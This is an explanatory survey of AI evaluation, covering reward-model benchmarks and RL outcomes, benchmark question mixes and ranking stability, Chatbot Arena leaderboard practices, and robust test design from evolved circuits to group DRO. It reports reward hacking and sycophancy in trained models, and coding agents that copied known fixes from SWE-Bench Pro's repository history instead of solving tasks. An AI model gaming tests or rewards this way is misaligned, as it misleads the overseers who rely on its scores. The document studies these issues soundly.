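*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model scores four responses to each prompt and is right if it gives the only correct one the highest score, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The responses come from 20 language models or from people.

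Malik and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in two uses. In best-of-16 sampling, a language model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. They also used each of 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on their tests.

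| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching training data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, with other training data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three deliberately bad ones | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

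The benchmark identified the bad reward models but did not help in choosing among the others. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, raised the language model's average by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. Without the three bad models, the correlation between benchmark score and the result of training is about −0.7. Most of this correlation comes from the five mismatched reward models, and among the nine matched ones there is hardly any.

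Coverage may be part of the explanation. Best-of-16 sampling can select a response at most 16 times as often as the language model writes it, so C is at most 16. In the two-response example, best-of-16 sampling would pick B only 1.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. The Llama-based reward models gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling, so they judged Tulu's ordinary responses well. Their weakness may lie in judging the responses that training moved towards, though Malik and colleagues did not test this directly. They cite evidence that training also depends on how widely a reward model's scores vary across the language model's responses, which accuracy does not measure.

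They conclude that developers should apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own language model rather than use the high-scoring model itself. They attribute the weaker results with other training data to a mismatch in prompts. But the matching data also included responses written by Tulu, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of training on those responses.

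*Chasing the Tail* (2025) trained three reward models on pairs of responses ranked by GPT-4.1, varying the source of the responses, then used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B-Base. The trained model's win rate was 26.8% with responses from Qwen itself and 22.4% with responses from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using both raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, unchanged at about 0.30. The paper suggests that the reward model learned from Gemini's responses to reward superficial features that a language model judge rates highly. This is plausible because GPT-4.1 both ranked the training pairs and judged the win rates.

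Later work also found that reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different training results. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same language model with two reward models of similar accuracy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), scores on the original RewardBench correlated overall with reward model quality but did not always predict training results. A reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to reward longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept response lengths much more stable.

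Which judge looks better also depends on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared an off-the-shelf judge with a version trained for judging, both of which reasoned before giving a verdict. The policy trained with the second judge reached a peak Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head comparisons) of 803, but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge was at 542.

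Benchmark designers are trying to make scores better predict how reward models perform in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a significantly higher correlation with the results of both best-of-N sampling and PPO than other benchmarks. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that as reward models improved, RewardBench scores became negatively correlated with training results among the top models. A benchmark that predicts well for current reward models may stop doing so once developers use its scores to select models.

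### Collecting judgements where training leads

The standard remedy is to collect new human judgements on the agent's current outputs, update the reward model and continue training. In the two-response example, 20 responses from the original language model have only a 2% chance of including B. Training with a penalty of 0.1 makes the error common enough to find, because B then makes up 12.9% of responses and 20 new ones have a 94% chance of including it. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows in theory that the result after several rounds depends on the combined coverage of the old and new data.

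Each round requires a new batch of judgements and a new training run. For the 8-billion-parameter models in Malik and colleagues' study, retraining the reward model would take about 64 GPU-hours per round, and reinforcement learning about 768. The judgements also take human labour, and in fields such as medicine they must come from experts.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, try to get most of the benefit from a single round. They choose outputs for an expert to label before the main training begins, favouring those that some plausible version of the trained model would produce often. In practice, they use a method they call envelope sampling, in which they optimise a model against the current, flawed reward and sample from it, giving extra weight to its rarer outputs.

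They analyse a case with one good output and K bad ones that the reward overrates. If K is 1,000 and the bad outputs together make up 0.1% of the original model's responses, their formulas imply that about 20,000 labels on envelope samples are enough to find every bad output with 95% probability. With samples from the original model, even 1.8 million labels would very likely leave enough errors for strong optimisation to exploit. These numbers assume that each label corrects the reward for only one output. A real reward model generalises from its labels, so it should need far fewer labels.

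In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reward hacking persisted when the reward was corrected with labels on the original model's outputs, but decreased when the labels were on envelope samples. The method assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the current one, and Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that this is usually impossible to verify.

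A cheaper check needs no human labels, only a way to detect the behaviour of interest. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes how developers can predict what will change if they replace one reward model with another. They sample about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy and score them with both reward models. For each behaviour, such as flattery, they calculate the covariance between the behaviour and the change in reward among responses to the same prompt, then average over prompts. A positive average predicts that the new reward model will encourage the behaviour more than the old one.

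The forecast applies only to the policy that generated the samples, so the recipe includes repeating the calculation at later checkpoints. Suppose the old reward model scores B correctly and the new one gives it a reward of 1. The covariance between answering B and the change in reward is p(1 − p), where p is B's current share of responses. This covariance is about 0.001 at the start of training and 0.25 once B makes up half the responses, so the first forecast has the right sign but understates the later incentive by a factor of 250.

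## How the mix of questions in a benchmark ranks AI models

A benchmark usually gives each model a single overall score, and that score depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains. Suppose a share w_k of the questions are of type k, and model f averages s_k(f) on them. Its overall score is

S(f) = w₁·s₁(f) + w₂·s₂(f) + … + w_K·s_K(f), where the weights add up to 1

A benchmark's overall score is the expected score under a test distribution, with the inputs grouped by type. Designers rarely state the weight of each type, and the weights often just reflect how many questions of each type they managed to collect.

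Suppose model X scores 90 on easy questions and 40 on hard ones, while model Y scores 70 on both. If a share w of the questions are easy, X scores 40 + 50w, so it leads only if w is above 60%. With 70% easy questions, X leads 75 to 70, and with 50% it trails 65 to 70. Both rankings are valid, because X is the better choice for someone who mostly asks easy questions and Y for someone who mostly asks hard ones.

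A model that scores higher than another on every type of question ranks above it whatever the mix. The mix therefore matters most for models that are close overall but have different strengths. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared 16 systems on a large collection of benchmarks and found that one common factor accounted for 67.1% of the variation in their benchmark scores. A system that does well on one benchmark therefore tends to do well on others, but the remaining variation is large enough that changing the mix could reverse some rankings. For individual tasks the figure was only 32.0%, though part of that drop probably comes from chance, which affects a single task's score more than an average over many tasks.

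### How designers choose the questions

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences and recorded how the designers had selected their questions. 12.3% of the benchmarks used only readily available material (convenience sampling), and another 27.0% used it in part. Only 17.1% drew any of their questions at random from a defined set of possibilities, including 7.0% that relied on random sampling alone.

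The most common approach, which 55.2% used at least in part, was to define a range of tasks and deliberately pick items from it. This can cover the range well, but the designers' choices determine how often each type of task appears.

A benchmark that reuses old material also inherits its mix of questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

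The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that were read twice. Still, a few misclassified papers could not explain why random sampling was so rare.

### Trying other weights

Giving every question the same weight makes sense if the questions are a random sample of the ones that matter. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models' results on four benchmarks resemble results on independent questions. It compared the real results with versions in which each model's right and wrong answers were shuffled across the questions. Models tended to succeed or fail on the same groups of questions significantly more in the real results than in the shuffled ones. In ANLI, which tests whether a model can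 tell if a statement follows from a passage, some of the shared failures involved arithmetic.

Questions that test the same weakness provide less information than the same number of independent questions. If n questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent questions. For 1,200 questions in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.2, that is about 430 independent questions.

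Ailem and colleagues also recalculated the scores with 100,000 sets of random weights. On ANLI, the top two models changed places in about half of them. Assigning random weights to individual questions in this way is equivalent to the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard method of estimating sampling error. The result therefore shows that the two models were roughly tied on ANLI's 1,200 questions, not that they had different strengths. On a news summarisation benchmark, random weights almost never changed the order.

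Other weightings, based on groups of questions with similar results, moved some models by up to five places in the ranking, but these changes don't isolate the effect of the question mix either. Two of the weightings left each group's total weight unchanged. A third gave the groups equal weight by keeping only one question from each, which adds noise.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, provide a more direct test, because they vary the influence of whole tasks. They replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share α of the answers survives, a model's score on the task changes from s to

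α·s + (1 − α)·p

where p is the score on the randomised answers and is the same for every model. The differences between models therefore shrink by a factor of α, exactly as if the task had lost that much weight. Zhang and Hardt then searched for the combination of changes that would disturb the overall ranking most.

| Benchmark | Models | Disagreement between tasks (0 to 1) | Pairs of models that change order | Largest move by one model |
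|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |

Benchmarks whose tasks ranked models less consistently were also more sensitive to these changes, with a correlation of 0.96 between this inconsistency and the share of pairs that changed order. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, since reweighting can't change a ranking that is the same on every task. Repeating one task many times would make a benchmark perfectly stable, but the benchmark would then measure only performance on that task.

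The numbers in the table are for extreme cases, in which a task can lose 99% or more of its weight. But the OpenLLM ranking was still unstable when no task could lose more than half its weight. About 13% of model pairs changed order, and one model moved about 45 places. A designer could give one task twice the weight of another without thinking much about it.

Some leaderboards count how often each model beats the others instead of averaging scores, so the ranking also depends on which models are included. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, three models are compared with each other on nine tasks, and models A and B have 10 wins each. A fourth model is then added. B beats it on all nine tasks and A beats it on six, so B now leads A by 19 wins to 16, although neither model has changed.

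### One index, two sets of tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines three benchmarks in its Coding Agent Index. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the company removed its version of SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 and added DeepSWE, a newer benchmark from the company Datacurve.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points after the change, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 took first place with 77. The article gives no earlier scores for the two Claude systems.

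Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. If the three benchmarks had equal weight, as they do in the current index, replacing the 31 with a 64 would add 33/3 = 11 points. That matches the rise in its index score, so its DeepSWE score was probably about 64.

The reason for the change was a fault in SWE-Bench Pro. Some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history instead of solving the problem. VentureBeat explains that the test environment contained the full history, including the correct fix, and that Datacurve's audit had caught Claude doing this. (Datacurve has an interest in the matter, as the maker of the replacement.)

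The new ranking therefore combines the effects of removing a faulty test and changing the mix. Excluding copied answers could lower a rival's score, but it could not raise Codex's score from 31 to 64. That increase must come from the new tasks or from other faults in the old ones, such as tests that reject correct solutions, which OpenAI's audit also found. To separate the two effects, someone would have to delete the solutions from SWE-Bench Pro's environment, run the same systems again and recalculate the old index.

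SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE contain different kinds of tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists four programming languages for that benchmark's public tasks, while DeepSWE has 113 problems in five languages. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* notes that DeepSWE's prompts are brief and SWE-Bench Pro's are detailed. A system that is good at filling in missing requirements could gain from a switch from SWE-Bench Pro to DeepSWE even if nobody had copied an answer.

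Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode in October. The November version of the index has 132 FrontierCode tasks, 66 tasks done in a terminal and 124 questions about existing code. Each of the three benchmarks counts for a third of the index, so one terminal task has twice the weight of one FrontierCode task. If every task counted equally, the terminal benchmark's share would fall from 33% to 20%.

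Benchmarks given equal weight in an average can still influence the ranking unequally. If the leading systems all score between 60 and 65 on one benchmark but between 30 and 70 on another, the second will largely determine their order. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) also criticizes averaging, for treating different measures as the same kind of quantity, and proposes ways to combine results according to users' preferences.

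### Working towards a known mix

Once developers know a benchmark's weights, they can concentrate on the questions that count most. Improving by g points on questions of type k raises the overall score by w_k·g, where w_k is the weight of that type. If 70% of the questions are easy and 30% are hard, a point gained on easy questions adds 0.7 to the overall score and a point gained on hard ones adds 0.3, even if most of the model's users ask hard questions.

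*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) formalizes the developer's problem. Training on each of a benchmark's datasets has a cost and can raise the model's score on that dataset by up to a certain amount. The developer must determine whether training on some selection of datasets within the budget would put the model in first place. When the ranking uses average scores, the developer wants the selection with the largest total weighted gain.

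This kind of adaptation can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Bean and colleagues point out that when many researchers try to improve scores on the same popular benchmark, the techniques that suit it survive.

This can happen even without a fixed list of questions, as on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The visitors' prompts make up the test distribution, and a statistical model turns their votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025.

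Singh and colleagues found that the site let some companies test several unreleased models privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 of them shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

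The gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error of roughly 20 points, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that error. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average. When the versions differ, the company also learns which one the Arena's visitors prefer. Singh and colleagues also simulated this, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

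Companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the Arena's test prompts and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with openly available weights received 29.7% between them. This is partly because the site showed some models much more often. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of the comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

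These prompts are a sample from the test distribution, so a company can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated how much that might help by training versions of a model with the same overall budget but different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from 0% to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited.

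That contrast is good evidence that most of the gain came from matching the Arena's prompts and its visitors' preferences. The experiment doesn't show that any particular company trained its models this way. The gain may still be useful, since the prompts come from real people, and someone who asks similar things may well prefer the resulting model. Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies would be easy for others to repeat.

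Singh and colleagues first asked the Arena's organisers about the unequal sampling in November 2024. The organisers responded the next month with a public policy in which they promised to sample models at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues say the disparities continued. They recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting each company to about three private versions at a time. Publishing every score would stop companies from hiding unlucky results, but companies would still find out which version visitors like best.

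### Remedies and their limits

Designers could say whose questions a benchmark represents. Bean and colleagues recommend defining what the benchmark measures, then sampling tasks at random, either from the whole range or within defined groups. If a benchmark were described as a sample of bug reports from open-source Python projects, a reader could judge whether those resemble their own work. But Ailem and colleagues emphasise that no single population of questions is right for a general-purpose model. Most buyers also don't know their own mix of questions. A company can measure its existing users' mix by building evaluations from production traffic, but what people ask may change when a better model arrives.

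Separate scores for each type of question let readers apply their own weights. Someone whose questions are 30% easy can work out that X would score 55 for them and Y 70. Artificial Analysis publishes the score for each benchmark in its index, so outsiders can see why Codex moved.

These separate scores are less precise than the overall score. For a model that gets 70% right, a test of 1,000 independent questions has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Splitting the test into 20 types of 50 questions raises the standard error to about 6.5 points for each type. The types can also be too broad. If "hard questions" includes both proofs and long calculations, the score for that group again combines them in proportions the reader can't see.

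*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers benchmarks that let users request comparisons under weights of their choice. This saves users the arithmetic, but each additional comparison also reveals information about the test questions, which developers could use to tune a model to them.

Evaluators could also report how much the ranking depends on the weights. For X and Y, it would be enough to say that X leads if more than 60% of the questions are easy. With more types of question, software such as *BenchBench* (2024), from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, can measure a benchmark's sensitivity. *Position* (2026) suggests publishing other checks beside the average, including how many tasks a model wins and how easily it loses its lead. It acknowledges that a fragile lead may mean either that the benchmark is varied or that the result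 depends on a few tasks. Readers who learn that a ranking is fragile still have to decide which weights to use.

A model is less likely to have memorised the answers to new or private questions. But developers can still prepare for the same types of question, and replacing questions can change the mix without anyone noticing. If the new questions are easier, scores will rise even if the models are no better. Designers can reduce this problem by keeping the share of each type constant and running some older models on the new questions.

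Outsiders also can't check a secret test. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of Expert-SWE, a benchmark on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without disclosing its contents. Ganhotra argues that every published score, including those on internal benchmarks, should come with an audit trail that covers manual reviews, hidden requirements and checks for leaked answers. The trail could also list each question type's share of the benchmark and the model's score on that type, which would show how much each type counts toward the overall score without revealing the questions.

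## Fixed test distributions designed to select robust solutions

People who know which conditions a solution must cope with can include them in the test distribution before scoring any candidates. The most direct way is to vary everything that should not affect the answer, including the physical conditions of the test.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, set out to evolve an electronic circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that can be rewired by changing the contents of its memory. Evolution altered the 1,800 bits that control 100 logic cells in one corner of the chip. Each candidate circuit ran on the real chip, and its score depended on how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The circuit had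 no clock to time the tones, and many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson tested each circuit on ten half-second tones and shuffled their order for every evaluation. The order should not matter, and shuffling it kept circuits from scoring well by alternating their output, as Ellefsen's networks did with food and poison. But he ran every test on the same corner of the same chip, at 31°C, give or take 5°C.

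After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. They probably influenced neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit worked over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but not far beyond it. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones sometimes flickered to the wrong value. Moving the circuit to a different part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, and it also did worse on another chip of the same model. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that circuits evolved to oscillate at a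 chosen frequency also changed frequency with the temperature and the individual piece of silicon.

The chip and its temperature are part of the input x, just as the tone is. Thompson's test distribution put all its probability on one place on one chip, so relying on the peculiarities of that place did not lower a circuit's score.

Evolution may have been close to finding a more robust circuit. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations there restored perfect performance. Thompson therefore planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that scores 100% on one chip and 93% on the other nine averages 93.7%, so it would rank below one that scores 95% on all ten. The chips can run in parallel, so the extra tests need not take longer.

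*On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998) and *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) use this approach. The second paper reports a circuit that worked across a specified range of conditions. Success was not guaranteed, because no set of chips can include every combination of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation.

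NASA engineers considered using several circuits instead of one robust circuit. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes a logic gate evolved at 27°C that became increasingly faulty as the temperature approached 180°C, so the engineers evolved a new gate for 180°C. *EHW Approach to Temperature Compensation of Electronics* proposes evolving a set of circuits, each for part of the temperature range. The device then needs a reliable way to switch between them.

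### Adding noise to whatever a simulation gets wrong

Most robots learn in simulation, where a controller can exploit details that the simulator gets wrong. Nick Jakobi proposed a remedy in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997). The designer picks out the few features of the world that the robot needs for its task and that the simulation represents reasonably well. The designer varies everything else so much between trials that no controller can score consistently well by relying on it. The chosen features also vary slightly, so controllers learn to tolerate small errors in them.

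In one of Jakobi's experiments, a small wheeled robot drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulation had to reproduce accurately which side was brighter, because the robot needed to detect this. It did not need to model accurately how light reflects off the walls, as long as it varied the reflections enough between trials that the robot could not rely on them.

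The timing of the random changes matters. Suppose a simulated distance sensor always reads 10% too high. Adding fresh noise to every reading does not help much, because the noise averages out and leaves the 10% error in place. Drawing a new error between −20% and +20% at the start of each trial forces the controller to work with sensors that are wrong in different ways.

Domain randomisation is the same idea applied to neural networks: training on situations drawn from a deliberately wide fixed distribution. Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. The hope is that reality will look like one more random variation. (The rescaled and negated inputs in *KernelBench-Verified* follow a similar principle.)

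OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) compared training with and without randomisation. A robot hand had to turn a block to one target position after another without dropping it. The real hand made a median of 13 successful turns in a row when training included randomised physics, sensor noise and other disturbances, and a median of 0 when it didn't.

The method is now routine in robotics. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for two models of humanoid robot on a single consumer graphics card. The simulation varied the robots' dynamics, made the ground rough and pushed the robots as they walked. This shows that wide randomisation can be done quickly on modest hardware when thousands of simulated robots run in parallel, though it does not show which variations were necessary.

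Randomisation protects only against errors that its ranges include. If a simulator has ten uncertain settings and each range has an independent 95% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. Designers also will not randomise an effect they never thought of, such as the coupling between Thompson's unconnected cells.

### Scoring by the worst group

If the inputs fall into known groups, a designer can select for performance on the group that a candidate handles worst. Let L_g(f) be the average loss of candidate f on group g, where the loss could be the share of wrong answers. The worst-group objective is

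minimise over f: the maximum over g of L_g(f)

Suppose one group makes up 95% of the inputs and another makes up 5%:

| Candidate | Errors on the 95% group | Errors on the 5% group | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | **3.9%** | 40% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 5.25% | **10%** |

The average selects A, and the worst-group score selects B. If the small group's share rises above 1 in 11, or about 9%, B also has the better average. B is a sensible choice for someone who expects the small group to be more common in deployment or thinks no group should face a 40% error rate.

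Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a way to train large networks on this objective, called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). During training, the method multiplies each group's weight by e^(η·L_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η sets how fast the weights adjust, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Groups with high losses gain weight, so each update to the network focuses more on them.

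On its own, group DRO often made little difference. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so all groups have nearly zero training loss and there is no worst group left to improve. The network can still fail on new examples from the small group because it has memorised the few it saw. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed unusually strong regularisation, meaning restrictions that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. With these restrictions, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on their three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

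Simpler methods often work about as well. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) balances the groups or classes by either discarding examples from the larger ones or giving the smaller ones more weight. Balancing matched the best existing methods, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. In the example above, equal weights give A an average error of 21% and B 7.5%, so balancing also selects B. The two approaches probably agree so often because the group with the worst results in the usual benchmarks is also one of the rarest.

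Balancing by discarding data can be wasteful. With 10,000 examples split 95 to 5, it keeps 500 from each group and throws away 90% of the data. Giving the small group more weight keeps all the data, but LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that when they balanced classes by weighting or by repeating examples, worst-group accuracy could fall as training went on, until it was no better than without balancing. Discarding data worked better in some cases, depending on how the groups were distributed within the classes. Larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable balancing.

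Scores for small groups are imprecise, as are separate scores for each type of benchmark question. When there are many small groups, the worst score may be due to chance.

The groups in the training data are often unknown. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a network normally, then trained a second network with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. If the first network relies on a shortcut, its mistakes will include many of the distinguishing inputs. The method closed about 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. But it also gives more weight to mislabelled examples, and they still needed group labels on a small validation set to tune it. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

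*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) presents another approach to unknown groups, which is to train several classifiers on top of one network and encourage each to rely on different features and examples. Across nine datasets, the combined classifiers often had better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods.

A designer can also minimise the average loss over the fraction α of inputs with the highest loss, which requires no group labels. No group that makes up at least α of the inputs can have a higher average loss than this, because the average already covers the worst inputs. The guarantee is strong but often too cautious, since the worst 5% of inputs, for example, will usually be a mixture of hard, ambiguous and mislabelled ones rather than a real group.

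### Drawing new samples or keeping the old ones

A small set of inputs is sometimes enough to prove a candidate correct. Panait and Luke, in *Methods for Evolving Robust Programs*, give the example of sorting networks, which sort a fixed number of items through a fixed series of comparisons. A network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list of numbers. A network for 16 items therefore needs only 65,536 tests, although it can receive infinitely many lists.

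Most problems have no such shortcut, so the tester has to sample test cases. Panait and Luke compared six ways of doing this on four standard problems, with 50 runs for each method. The first used the same random sample for all programs throughout the run. The second drew a new sample for each program, and the third drew one for each generation. The fourth, fitness sharing, also drew a new sample for each generation but gave more weight to cases on which the population as a whole did poorly. The last two used coevolution, which evolves the test cases alongside the programs and is covered in the next section.

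| Problem | Sampling methods with the best results |
|---|---|
| Fitting a formula to data | Coevolution; new sample each generation; fitness sharing |
| Guiding a simulated ant to food | Both forms of coevolution |
| Selecting one of eight input bits | New sample for each program; fitness sharing |
| Deciding whether the number of ones among four bits is even | Coevolution with fitness sharing; fitness sharing |

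No method was best on every problem, but the fixed sample was never in the top group. This is consistent with overfitting, since a program can adapt to the particular 16 cases used in every generation. Panait and Luke used small samples and did not test other sizes, so a large enough fixed sample might have done better.

New samples also have a drawback, because two programs may be tested on inputs of different difficulty. Suppose one program is right on 80% of inputs and another on 70%, and each is tested on its own 16 random inputs. The worse program then scores higher about one time in five. Testing every program in a generation on the same inputs makes the comparison fairer, and changing the inputs for the next generation still prevents programs from adapting to a particular set.

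### Filtering candidates case by case

Panait and Luke also asked whether results should be averaged, and suggested the minimum, the median or a measure of spread as alternatives. When scores lie between 0 and 1, rare inputs have little influence on the average, but when errors have no upper limit, rare inputs can dominate it. In *Guidelines for defining benchmark problems in Genetic Programming*, Nicolau, Agapitos and colleagues drew 50,000 points from a formula whose output had a median of 32. The middle half of the outputs lay within a range of about 6, but the largest was about 250 million. A few outputs that large would determine almost all of the average squared error.

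Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, considers test cases one at a time instead of combining their scores. To choose each parent for the next generation, it puts the test cases in a new random order and keeps only the candidates with the best score on the first case. It filters the remaining candidates on the second case, then the third, until one candidate remains or the cases run out. If several remain, it picks one at random.

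Suppose a population contains a generalist that scores 0.7 on each of four cases, a specialist that scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, and another that scores 0, 0, 1 and 1. Selection by average score would choose the generalist every time. Under lexicase selection, whichever case comes first eliminates the generalist and one specialist, so each specialist becomes a parent half the time. Their offspring might combine both skills and solve all four cases.

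*Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection* (Helmuth, Spector and Matheson, 2015) tested the method on four problems whose solutions must be right on every case, such as designing a digital multiplier and counting the words in a file. Lexicase selection helped solve them and kept the population more varied than standard methods did. It is less suitable for choosing a single program to deploy, because in the example above it would reject the only program that does reasonably well on everything.

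The mix of cases still affects which candidates are selected. If 5 of 100 cases come from a rare group, one of them comes first only 5% of the time. A candidate that beats every other candidate on each of those five still becomes a parent at least that often, however poor its average, so rare cases have more influence than they do in an average. With continuous errors, exact ties are so unusual that the first case often determines the parent by itself. A later version of the method therefore keeps every candidate whose error is close to the best on the current case.

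### Evolving the range of test inputs

Random tests can be much more effective if they come from the right range. For example, a program that classifies triangles has to recognise when all three sides are equal. If each side is a random whole number from 0 to 100, this happens in about one in 10,000 tests, compared with one in 25 if each side is from 1 to 5. *Subdomain-Based Test Data Generation* (Patrick, Alexander and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier work in which 25 tests from the smaller range exercised every branch of such a program. In another study, more than 8,000 tests from the full range reached less than half of the branches.

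Patrick, Alexander and colleagues (2013), in *Using Mutation Analysis to Evolve Subdomains for Random Testing*, used a computer to search for input ranges that were good at exposing bugs. They made many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate bug, such as a changed comparison or arithmetic operator. A test exposes a bug if the faulty copy and the original give different outputs. The search started with a random range for each input, changed the limits slightly, and kept the change if tests drawn from the new ranges exposed more bugs.

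On a program that compares the weights of balls, ten tests from the evolved ranges exposed about 85% of the bugs. Ten tests with inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 exposed 36%, and a hundred exposed 76%. With 1,000 tests, uniform sampling exposed all the bugs and the evolved ranges had no advantage. The method is therefore most useful when running many tests is impractical, for instance because a person has to check each output.

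The range of the inputs mattered much more than the shape of the distribution within it. For the ball-weighing program, switching from uniform to exponential sampling raised the score by 13.4%, while evolving the ranges had raised it by 134%. But uniform sampling was not best for any of the eight programs.

The search can fail if no starting range exposes enough bugs to guide it. An aircraft collision-avoidance program skips most of its code unless one input exceeds 600, so ranges that started between 0 and 100 exposed only about 5% of its bugs. To solve this, the researchers divided some of the program's constants by 10, evolved ranges for the altered program, and scaled the ranges back up. In their 2015 paper, they automated this step by temporarily loosening conditions in the program's code.

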